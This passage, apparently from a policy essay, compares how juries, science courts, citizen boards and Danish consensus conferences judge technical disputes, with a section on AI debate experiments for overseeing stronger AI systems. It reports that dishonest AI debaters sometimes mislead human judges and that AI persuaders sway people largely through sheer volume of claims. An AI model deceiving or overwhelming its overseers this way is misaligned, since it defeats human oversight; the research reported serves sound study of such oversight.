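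Hsu's case is harder to explain in this way, because her jury considered whether Autopilot had performed safely, which is close to what the Miami jury decided. The clearest difference is that Hsu was suing as a driver who had ignored the warnings, while Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a parked car. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, most states would give nothing to a driver who bore 67% of the fault. But sympathy for blameless victims can't be the whole explanation, because Lee's passengers had done nothing wrong either.

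The Miami jury also had the recovered file and the record of 23 strikeouts. The three trials differed in too many ways to tell whether its members simply trusted Tesla less than the Californian jurors did. The trials were also not a fair sample of Autopilot disputes, because Tesla settled others, including one over a driver's death that it settled on the eve of trial.

### Engineering questions and ordinary ones

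The Miami jury needed expert knowledge to answer some questions, such as whether light pressure on the accelerator disabled the emergency brakes and whether any system available in 2019 could have stopped the car. Whether a week's lockout would have changed the outcome was partly an engineering question and partly a guess about the driver's habits.

Jurors needed very little of that knowledge for other questions, such as whether the warnings were adequate. Tesla said the car gave McGee an audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. Bloom's summary of the pre-trial record lists a visual alert 66 seconds before the impact and then nothing until Autopilot shut itself off, 1.65 seconds before it. Both accounts can be true if most of Tesla's alerts came in the first nine of those 75 seconds, and anyone can check that against a timeline. McGee had not read the manual, so Tesla argued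 that poor warnings could not have caused the crash. Bloom let the claim go to trial anyway, partly because the risks might be hard to extract from a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025). Jurors could judge that from their own experience of touchscreens.

Tesla's records showed that one customer kept setting off the warnings, and the company had neither trained him nor restricted him beyond the usual strikeouts. Whether that was good enough is a judgement about how much care a company owes to strangers, and engineers have no special authority on that either.

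The jury could have found against Tesla without settling the dispute over the brakes. If it thought that Autopilot should never have worked on Card Sound Road, it only had to accept that the car could identify the road and that McGee would probably have paid more attention if he had been steering. Nobody outside the jury room knows whether it reasoned this way. The plaintiffs offered four theories, one about warnings and three about the design, and Tesla complained that the verdict did not show which had persuaded the jurors. The verdict is therefore poor evidence of whether they understood shadow mode. Separate questions on the verdict form would have given the appeals court more information, though such questions went badly wrong in the Woburn trial.

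In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a suit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. Her lawyers attacked features such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically. The jurors judged these features largely from the companies' internal documents, which her lawyers used to argue that the companies had known of the risks to young users and kept the features. Lay people can read such documents well, because they record what staff believed and what managers chose to do about it. But the documents could not show how much of the woman's distress came from the apps and how much from the rest of her life, which Meta blamed. The jury had to rely on experts who disagreed about that, as the Miami jury did when it decided what McGee would have done in a different car.

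## The science court proposal and experiments with expert debate

The idea of holding separate hearings on disputed technical facts goes back to 1967, when the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment". As Jurs (2010) explains in *Science Court*, Kantrowitz had in mind "mixed decisions", in which a government has to settle a political or moral question before scientists agree on the underlying facts. Governments usually sent such questions to advisory committees, but Kantrowitz complained that committee members had often already made up their minds and seldom had to answer to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific question from the political one, bar advocates from acting as judges, and publish the outcome.

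In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of distinguished judges, which made the plan look much more like a court. The sociologist Allan Mazur had by then worked out a similar procedure independently, and Mazur (1993) recalls in *The Science Court* how Kantrowitz got the Ford administration to set up a task force that included them both. Its 1976 report in the journal *Science* described a hearing that would run roughly like this:

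1. The organisers choose a dispute that matters to public policy and turn it into factual questions. The National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds research, pays for the first case.
2. Groups with an interest in the dispute apply to argue it, and the court picks a case manager for each side, much as an agency picks a contractor.
3. A referee, who is a scientist with a lawyer to advise, keeps order. The judges are established scientists from neighbouring fields, so they can follow the argument without having taken a side in it.
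4. Each case manager submits statements of fact, which the other accepts or challenges. Any statement that nobody challenges goes straight into the final report.
5. The case managers defend the challenged statements in public and cross-examine each other.
6. The judges publish the agreed facts, their findings on the disputed ones, and a list of points that the evidence cannot settle. They may suggest research that would settle them.

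The judges would say nothing about policy. They might estimate how many cancers a power station's radiation would cause, but somebody else would decide whether the electricity was worth the risk. The task force wrote, "We have no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" (quoted in Field, 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*).

Journalists called the plan the "science court", a name Kantrowitz never liked. About 250 people met in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976 to discuss it, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial run. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the White House lost interest.

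### Keeping facts apart from values

People who want different policies tend to cite different facts. In the 1970s, hundreds of scientists signed a newspaper advertisement against nuclear power, and hundreds of others signed one in favour. A hearing confined to facts would make this bias easier to see. It would also limit the power of experts. Scientists may be the right people to estimate how many cancers a dose of radiation will cause, but Mazur argued that they have no special wisdom about how many a society should accept. The task force wanted to prevent tyranny as Pascal defined it, the extension of authority beyond competence.

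The physicist Barry Casper objected that deciding which facts deserve a hearing already involves values. He also thought that facts stripped of their political setting were the opposite of what the public needed. Other critics attacked the procedure. One argued that anybody competent to judge a technical dispute would already have firm views on it, and another that cross-examination makes a hearing fair but does not make its result true. Some feared that the findings would sound more final than the judges intended and that scientists with minority views would lose their funding.

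Mazur tested the separation of facts at Syracuse University, in a dispute over whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines harm health. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, two scientists who warned of a hazard, had testified in the same hearings as their opponents but had never discussed the disagreement with them directly. Mazur asked the pair for a list of factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and their opponents found it much better. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that the factual questions could be treated separately. Kantrowitz ran fuller hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth, on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York State and on "Star Wars" missile defence.

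In each of these exercises the two sides disagreed about less than they had thought, and the few remaining disputes could not be settled without more data. Mazur concluded that the judges were unnecessary. A referee could help the two sides list the points they agreed on and the smaller number they did not. Mazur was one of the proposal's inventors, and the participants were in something like a university seminar, where nobody stood to lose money. But exchanging lists takes little effort, and it could spare a jury days of testimony about points that neither side really disputes.

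In the invented hacking case, the lists would probably show that both experts accept both scores, the developer's 41% without tools and the state's 60% with them. The remaining question is whether the promise to test the model meant a test with tools, which no scientist can settle by experiment. Casper's objection is strong here, because a court that asked only "what would the model score with ordinary tools?" would have accepted the state's idea of a fair test before the hearing began. The court could avoid this by asking for the score under each set of conditions and leaving a jury to decide which conditions the promise covered.

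Field thinks a science court would be more useful for making rules than for deciding what one party did. That seems right for AI too, because a finding that competent testers always give a model tools would be useful in every later dispute, while a finding about one model would be out of date within months.

### The power line in Minnesota

The proposal came closest to a real test in Minnesota, where utilities planned to run a high-voltage line across farmland in the west of the state. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) reports that state environmental regulators held public hearings, rejected claims that the line would harm people's health, and allowed construction. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the decision. Farmers blocked surveyors from their fields, protesters damaged equipment, and somebody shot and injured a guard.

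Early in 1977 the new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court. A small grant paid for a mediator to negotiate terms between the utilities and the line's opponents. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* describes the opponents' newsletter from that December, which carried articles calling for a science court and for a halt to construction. The mediator never got the two sides to agree on a procedure, and the attempt was over by the spring of 1978 without a hearing.

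Kantrowitz's supporters said that Perpich had stepped in too late, when both sides were already committed to their positions. Timing was probably not the only problem. The utilities had permission to build, so a hearing on health risks could only delay them or reopen a question they had won. Mazur found that in every exercise of this kind, the side losing the policy fight wanted a hearing and the side winning it had to be persuaded to take part. A finding on health would also not have settled the farmers' other grievance, that the line crossed their fields.

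Casper, who co-wrote an account of the failure, was not a neutral observer. According to Tripp's *Farmers Topple Towers* (1980), he and one of the protesting farmers ran against Perpich in the 1978 Democratic primary and won 20% of the vote. Kantrowitz insisted that nobody had tried a science court in Minnesota and that the mere threat of one had worked elsewhere. He said it had brought together the two sides of an argument over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice.

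An AI developer that has already released its model is in much the same position as the utilities. It would have little reason to volunteer for a hearing on whether its tests were sound, especially one run by scientists who could follow the details. Juries have a large practical advantage over anything like Kantrowitz's court because a lawsuit doesn't require the developer's consent. Jurs would solve the consent problem by having Congress create a federal court for complex scientific cases, with expert judges and the ordinary power to make defendants appear.

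### Citizens as the jurors

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk has revived the idea of a science court, with lay people as judges. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, an interview about her book *Politics and Expertise*, she keeps Kantrowitz's opposing scientists but drops the other two main features of his design. A randomly selected jury of citizens listens while scientists defend two rival policies, such as a strict lockdown and a looser one, and question each other about the evidence. The jurors then choose one of the policies and may draw on their political beliefs in doing so.

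Pamuk thinks this repairs two faults in the original. Participants no longer have to pretend that the science can be debated apart from how people will use it, and the decision no longer belongs to what she calls a "fairly elitist institution" of scientists. She also wants the public to watch scientists disagree. Advisory bodies tend to argue in private and then present a united front. She believes this backfired in 2020, when American officials unanimously told people not to wear masks and then reversed themselves. She argues that the reversal would have damaged trust less if the public had heard the dissenters at the start.

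Pamuk concedes that some people who see scientists disagree may decide that scientists know nothing. She answers that an open argument also shows how narrow the disagreement is, since nobody on either side will claim that vaccines are useless. She concedes too that such a jury would need a better scientific education than most citizens now have.

Pamuk's version is attractive for a compliance dispute because Kantrowitz's judges could say only what the technical evidence shows, while her jurors could also say whether the company did enough. The process would closely resemble a trial, except that the scientists would question each other directly, without lawyers. That might help, since most of the lawyers in the mock-trial research did not plan to raise a study's design flaws when cross-examining an expert. Letting jurors choose freely between policies fits a compliance dispute less well, because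 the law or the contract has already fixed what the company owed. Jurors who dislike AI companies should not be able to raise that standard afterwards.

Kantrowitz and Pamuk both assume that less knowledgeable people will get closer to the truth by watching experts attack each other's arguments. In the mock trials with planted flaws, an opposing expert mostly made jurors doubt all the experts. Since 2023, AI safety researchers have tested the same assumption on questions with known answers.

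### A judge who has not read the story

AI researchers took up debate because people increasingly have to check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so the honest side would usually win.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tried this first with human debaters, using difficult questions about science-fiction stories that each had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers in short written turns. The judge had not read it and saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, mostly members of a university debating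 team, took turns as debater and judge. In the comparison condition, the judge questioned a single adviser, who was assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 sessions with one adviser. They started with almost no idea of the answer, so guessing would have been right half the time. People who can read the whole story would get about 92% right. The debates were also shorter than the sessions with one adviser and revealed only about 3.5% of the text. A human adviser who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, usually because the judge never drew out the passage that would have exposed the lie, whereas in a debate the opponent supplies it.

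Debate did not help when the AI model GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% of the time with one adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 repeated itself, quoted little new material and told lies that were unconvincing enough for judges to catch often.

In 46% of the debates that misled judges, the honest debater had overlooked evidence that would have helped. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Jurors cannot cut a trial short, but some make up their minds early, as the jurors in the Texas asbestos case did.

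A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same kind of story and a stronger model, which wrote sixteen versions of each argument and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with one adviser and 88% after a debate. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the transcript, which is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes that jurors' questions will make a confusing trial clearer.

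These judges were not much like jurors. Khan and colleagues started with 30, kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their answers best, and gave them weeks of practice. The judges could also trust the quotations, because software checked each one against the text. Khan and colleagues say that without such a check a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would never know.

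### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, moved the experiment from an obscure science-fiction story to COVID-19, about which many people have strong feelings. They recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each person answered, then questioned either two AI debaters or one AI adviser, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% over 448 debates and fell from 61% to 60% over 448 sessions with one adviser.

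The adviser did the most harm to people who were already right. When people started with the correct answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% ended with the correct answer. Debate especially protected the mainstream group. The sceptics improved under both arrangements, and their extra gain from debate was small enough to be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known subjects, such as mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. They recruited 507 people online across five versions of the experiment and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the subject. People who then read a short debate between two copies of a strong AI model went from 41% right to 58%, while those who consulted one adviser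 went from 51% to 49%.

| Share of correct answers | With no help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50%, by guessing | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | about 50%, by guessing | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% before the adviser, 63% before the debate | 60% | 70% |
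| Carro and colleagues | 51% before the adviser, 41% before the debate | 49% | 58% |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks. The percentages mean that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 were right after it, so the debate clearly moved people toward the right answer. But if all 92 had tossed a coin, 53 or more would have been right about one time in eleven. The group that read a debate also started ten points lower than the group with an adviser, so it had more room to improve.

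Much of the difference between the rows may come from whether judges had evidence they could check. In the story experiments, a debater could win by quoting a real sentence from the text. The COVID debaters could cite published research. Carro's debaters had no text to quote, so their judges had to go by which argument sounded better. The judges also differed greatly in practice and motivation, so the comparison is only suggestive. Carro and colleagues mention earlier experiments on the same kind of story in which short debates did not help.

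These experiments compare debate with a weak alternative, a single adviser whom the researchers order to argue for a falsehood half the time. Such an adviser is close to the worst expert a court could find, and *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people use AI advice, notes that other researchers have criticised this kind of comparison as a benchmark. The experiments therefore show that two hired experts are usually better than one, but not that they are better than one honest expert, such as a neutral scientist a judge can appoint.

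Carro and colleagues also let some people discuss the debate for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four with a coordinator. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63% before and 62% after. Counting the votes of people who had not discussed the question gave 62.5%, and giving confident people's votes more weight gave 65%. Voting added very little, since individuals in the same data were already right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, though Carro and colleagues present it as the best way to combine several judges. Juries talk for hours, so a few minutes online is a poor test of what their discussions achieve. Still, the result resembles the one from Wilmington, where discussion barely improved jurors' understanding of the DNA evidence.

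Confidence was a better guide to accuracy. Of the people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate, 74% were right. The pattern was stronger among Khan's judges, who were right on 94% of the answers they were most sure of. A verdict form normally doesn't record confidence, so a jury that is barely persuaded returns the same verdict as one with no doubts.

### When one side argues much better

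In all of these experiments the two debaters were about equally good, and the AI debaters were usually copies of the same model. Lawsuits don't require the two sides to be equally skilled, and AI may widen the gap between a party that can afford the best help and one that can't.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In the first of four experiments, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation, and earned more the more they persuaded. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders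 in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI average. In a later experiment, an AI raised about three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers who had worked for a firm that collected for the charity.

The reason seems to be volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

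The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate also had almost no relationship with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. This undercuts the usual legal assumption that jurors can recognize a credible witness. Most of the persuasive effect had faded five to ten months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a jury decides within days of the closing arguments.

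These people heard only one side, by text, on political questions that have no correct answer. An opponent in the room would have challenged some of those 37 claims. An AI system also cannot take the witness stand. It can draft an expert's report, suggest lines of cross-examination and rehearse a witness, though coaching may do less than feared. The debaters who practised against the AI for eight hours made more claims in each conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

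Whether the truth can survive a mismatch depends on how much of an advantage it gives. Khan and colleagues rated their AI debaters with the Elo system that chess players use, giving each debater one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the wrong one. If the honest side has rating H and the dishonest side has rating D, then:

chance that the judge picks the honest side = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − H) ÷ 400))

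The debaters generally had higher ratings when they argued for the truth, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive, at least when AI models were the judges. Suppose, for illustration, that arguing for the truth adds 100 rating points. Between two equally skilled debaters, the honest one would win 64% of the time, but if the dishonest one were 200 points more skilled, the honest one would win only 36%. Any advantage from arguing for the truth has a limit, so a sufficiently better advocate can overcome it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with several games in which debate was the most reliable way for a weaker overseer to check a stronger AI, but every method, including debate, failed more often as the gap in ability widened.

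A judge can already limit the hours that each side gets, and Hackenburg's result with the slowed-down AI suggests that such limits remove much of the benefit of sheer quantity. The debate experiments also limited each turn to 100 or 150 words. A judge could go further and make each side choose a small number of factual claims and tie each one to a document, a log entry or a test that the other side can rerun. That would bring a trial closer to the story experiments, where debate worked best.

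Debate would not help a party that cannot see the evidence. Both debaters in those experiments could read the whole story, so the honest one could search it for a sentence that exposed a lie. In the hacking case, the state's expert would see only what the developer handed over before trial. Almost half of the mistaken verdicts in Michael's human debates came after an honest debater who had read everything missed something useful. An expert who has seen only part of the record will miss more.

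## The Cambridge residents who reviewed gene-splicing research

In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried something close to what Pamuk now proposes. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for gene-splicing, then a new technique, and its biologists disagreed about whether the work was safe. The city asked a board of residents to hear both sides and recommend what to do, though an official picked the members instead of drawing them by lottery.

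The experiments used recombinant DNA, DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. A researcher would put a gene from a virus, for example, into the bacterium *E. coli*, which then copied the gene every time it divided. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. Critics feared that a worker or a drain might carry altered bacteria out of the laboratory and start a new disease.

In 1974 prominent biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments. Participants at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that the work could go on with precautions. On June 23, 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most American biomedical research, published its guidelines for the research.

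### Two kinds of barrier

The guidelines ranked experiments by how dangerous they might be and set two kinds of barrier for each. Physical containment meant keeping the organisms in the room, and had four levels, from P1 to P4. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* describes a P3 laboratory, the kind Harvard wanted, as having limited access, sterilisation equipment and a special waste system. Biological containment meant using organisms that would probably die if they got out. A strain rated EK2, for instance, was a weakened *E. coli* that rarely survived outside a laboratory. Using a weaker strain could sometimes make up for a less secure room.

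AI safety frameworks tie safeguards to an estimated level of danger in much the same way. The NIH guidelines also left much of the checking to the institutions doing the work. Each university had to set up its own biohazards committee, and private companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines.

Harvard announced its plans in the classified section of a local paper. The notice mentioned "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of how the Boston area came to regulate this research. A cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* then reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for a car park. He called public hearings. At one, according to a transcript from MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he told the scientists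 to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room did not understand their abbreviations.

The hearings settled little. Councillors asked whether the risk was zero, and the scientists answered with probabilities, which Cambridge Day (2026) says laypeople received badly. After the second hearing, the council voted five to four to halt for three months experiments that needed a P3 or P4 laboratory, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the halt until February 1977, and it also voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

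### Who sat on the board and what it did

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained the choice of members in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had considered a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but thought the partisans would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists, because disagreement among scientists had caused the problem and he doubted he could find any who had not already made up their minds. So he telephoned or wrote to residents "from different walks of life" and asked them to serve.

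The nine he appointed included a businessman and former mayor, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, a nurse who was also a social worker, and a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital. None of them did biological research, but one was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. Another, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was a science policy specialist who sympathised with Science for the People, a left-wing group campaigning against the research. Lawyers would probably have kept both men off a jury. The city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, was the first chairman but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left four men and four women as voting members. The former mayor, Daniel Hayes, took over as chairman.

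The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. It met twice a week for about four months, so a typical meeting must have lasted around three hours. The witnesses included NIH officials, well-known advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. The Woburn jury heard far more testimony, but the Cambridge board could choose its own witnesses and return to subjects it had not understood.

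For the central disagreement, the board acted like a jury that also ran the trial. Its members brought in scientists from both sides, and *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025) describes them cross-examining the scientists on the case for and against. The scientists had to answer each other's objections in front of the people who would then vote. According to Scheffler, the board saw itself as a "citizens' court" and wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city.

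That standard put the burden of proof on the universities, whereas in the hacking case it would fall on the state. Nobody could have met the standard in 1976. The Economist's *One city's concern* reported that the board thought neither the risks nor the benefits of the experiments were properly known. A jury that reached the same conclusion and applied the reasonable-doubt standard would have had to find against Harvard. The board could instead allow the research on conditions, an option that verdict forms rarely include.

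### The findings and the ordinance

On January 5, 1977, the board unanimously recommended to the council that research go ahead in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The council wrote these into law on February 7 by nine votes to none. Vellucci voted for the law after his amendment to ban the research failed, but he filed an affidavit recording his dislike of it.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everybody in the city, including companies, and added these main requirements:

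- Every P3 experiment had to use organisms with at least EK2 biological containment.
- Institutions had to write a manual of procedures and train all laboratory staff in safety.
- Each university's biohazards committee had to include a technician and a local resident with no ties to the university.
- Institutions had to check that their bacterial strains were pure and test whether the altered organisms resisted common antibiotics.
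- They had to try to detect whether the organisms were surviving in workers' intestines, and report any unusual illness among staff to the city.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories.

Cambridge banned experiments for which the NIH required stricter containment than P3 with EK2. An institution that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close its laboratory. If the NIH later lowered the containment level it had set for an experiment in June 1976, the change did not apply in Cambridge until the city committee approved it.

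The board also recommended measures that only the federal government could take, such as applying the NIH guidelines to industry and keeping a national register of laboratory workers. Krimsky explained the reason for the register in comments printed with Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*. He said the guidelines concentrated on the short-term risk of spreading an organism, but some diseases take years to appear, and nobody could trace them without a list of who had been exposed.

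### How well the board judged the risk

Two scientists who disagreed about the research both thought the board had done well. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed it, said that the board had educated itself successfully and "exercised sober judgement" (quoted in Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*). Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed. Their agreement is better evidence than praise from the winning side alone. But neither man knew the true risk, so it shows only that they found the process fair and the result tolerable.

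Meselson's one reservation was about the EK2 rule. He thought the board's conditions for P3 laboratories would have been safe enough for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the rule added "one more caution" at "not much trouble to the researcher". Hayes underestimated the trouble. After the ordinance passed, the MIT virologist and Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained to the university's provost that it forbade work he could legally have done under the NIH guidelines. The new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, was unmoved and thought that researchers who lacked a safe enough organism had a reason to create one.

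Later experience suggests that the board was right to allow the research and that most of its extra precautions guarded against a small danger. Cambridge Day reports that no known public health crisis anywhere has since been linked to recombinant DNA. The NIH relaxed its guidelines so quickly that, according to Leber, Harvard never used its new laboratory for P3 work. In 1982 a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge, which is close to the accident people had feared in 1976. Biogen's president took water samples from the sewers, and the company told the public that the organism was not dangerous.

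None of this was knowable in January 1977, so hindsight is a harsh test of the precautions. It is a fairer test of the recommendation to proceed, which a more frightened board would not have made. The board also overlooked deliberate misuse of the technology. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on the early experiments, told the Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and "completely ignored" deliberate misuse. The city was partly responsible, because Sullivan's letter had asked only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. But the scientists do not seem to have pressed the subject either, and a lay panel can hardly be expected to raise a danger that none of its expert witnesses mentions.

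### Endorsement or correction

The sceptical reading is that the board gave civic approval to what scientists had already decided. Leber says that the ordinance essentially followed the NIH guidelines and that historians later inflated the episode into a model of public participation. Time's *Doomsday* called the city's standards "only slightly more strict". Hayes said that the additions came from other groups' reports, and that the EK2 rule came from a study at the University of Michigan, where two faculty committees had approved the research almost unanimously. The lay panel and the academic committees therefore gave the same main answer, which counts against the fear that ordinary people would panic but also makes it hard to say what the laypeople contributed.

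The way Sullivan chose the members is a more serious weakness. Park and Thacher admired the board but conceded that a city could not rely on this method, because its success depended on the official using it. A manager who wanted Harvard's goodwill could have chosen eight other respectable residents and got a different report, though nobody convened a second board to test this.

Much of what people believe about the board comes from Krimsky, who was one of its members. Leber notes that reviewers of Krimsky's later book on the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy*, accused him of bias. His claim that the board made a "sensible and thoughtful" decision should be discounted as much as any juror's opinion of their own jury.

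Some of the board's criticisms hold up without his endorsement, though. He reports that members noticed how often scientists argued from analogy or evolutionary theory instead of data, and that some doubted whether a test done under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. This doubt is sound, and it applies directly to an AI developer that tests a model under controlled conditions and sells it for use in messier ones. The board's conditions on technicians, training and illness reports also addressed a real gap, because the people most likely to swallow the bacteria had little say on the committees that were supposed to protect them. The board could raise these issues without knowing molecular biology because they concern how people behave at work.

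The board was useful again in 1980, when Biogen wanted to open a laboratory and the city called the members back. They asked how the company would dispose of its waste and learned that some of the neighbourhood's sewer pipes were wooden, more than a century old and known to leak into basements, a local problem that no federal guideline would have covered. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer.

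By the spring of 1979, the Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that it could not enforce anything. Biogen discovered that the council had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules a year after passing them. Scheffler shows that the company wanted the rules restored because settled rules were safer for its investment than a dispute with the neighbours. The council passed a new version in 1981. The committee still exists, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge.

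### What an AI company's secrets would change

The board had an easier job than a jury in a compliance dispute, because it was writing a rule for future work rather than deciding whether Harvard had broken one. It also had several advantages that a panel judging AI compliance would have to work to get.

The halt on research gave the residents time for their review. Harvard and MIT could not start their P3 experiments until the city decided, so they had strong reason to send good witnesses and answer questions promptly. Harvard lost little by waiting, since its laboratory would not be ready until May or June of 1977. The delay affected MIT more, because some of its P3 laboratories were ready. The Minnesota utilities had no such reason to cooperate.

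With Sullivan's approval, the board could also hire scientific consultants and clerical staff. It could ask for laboratory plans and reports from the universities' biohazards committees. Jurors have no such staff and depend on what the lawyers choose to show them.

The Cambridge board's greatest advantage was probably that experts on both sides were willing to take part. Cambridge had Nobel laureates who opposed the research and others who supported it, and they worked in the same buildings. The science was published, so a critic at Harvard knew as much about the methods as an advocate did. The board's cross-examination worked because scientists on each side could tell when the other side was leaving something out. Outside experts would lack that knowledge of an unreleased AI model, and the employees who have it may have signed confidentiality agreements.

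Secrecy would also limit public hearings. The Cambridge board held some sessions in public, but an AI company could fairly object to discussing its hacking exercises that way. A panel could hear that evidence in private, as courts do with trade secrets. The ordinance suggests another partial remedy. An AI company's internal safety committee could include an outside resident who sees test results as they arrive. The company's employees on the committee could outvote the resident or withhold information, but the resident would at least know which records to ask for later.

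Biogen was also a private company, but it answered the board's questions in 1980 because it needed the city's approval to open. An AI developer usually needs no permit, so a panel that wanted its test records would need a court to compel their release.

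## The Danish consensus conference

The Cambridge board dealt with one local emergency, and it worked partly because a conscientious official picked its members. Denmark made lay review of technology routine. Its parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to advise it and to encourage public debate, and the Board began holding consensus conferences a year later. Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, traces the idea to conferences that the US National Institutes of Health began in 1977 to settle a controversy over breast cancer screening. Those conferences relied on experts, whereas the Danes used laypeople and widened the subject from medicine to any disputed technology.

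The Board held more than 20 conferences before the Danish government dissolved it in 2011, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public-participation projects. A private foundation now continues the work.

### From the first weekend to the final report

The public part of a conference lasts four days, but the choices that do most to shape it come earlier. Accounts by Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, and Participedia together give this sequence:

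1. The Board's governors choose a subject from suggestions that politicians, companies, organisations and members of the public send in.
2. Staff recruit 14 to 16 citizens of varied backgrounds. They also appoint a planning committee of six to eight specialists to keep the conference balanced between disciplines.
3. A writer, often a science journalist, prepares an introduction to the subject, which the planning committee has to accept.
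4. The citizens meet to study the material and write the questions they want answered. They choose their experts from names that the committee suggests.
5. On the first public day, the experts present their answers. On the second, the citizens and the audience question them further.
6. The citizens withdraw to write a report that all of them can accept.
7. They present the report on the last day, and the Board sends it to parliament and the press.

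The citizens often work on their report into the early hours of the morning, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*. When they present it, the experts may point out factual errors but may not change the opinions. Juries have no such check; in the Texas asbestos case, a reader of the draft verdict could have told the jurors that they were including expenses the judge had told them to ignore.

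Correction only works where the experts agree on the fact, though. In the hacking case, the company's head of testing could offer 41% as a "correction" to the state's 60%, and the citizens still wouldn't know which figure was right. After its 1995 conference on gene therapy, the Board published *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, which contains both expert papers and the citizens' report. Readers could therefore look for mistakes themselves.

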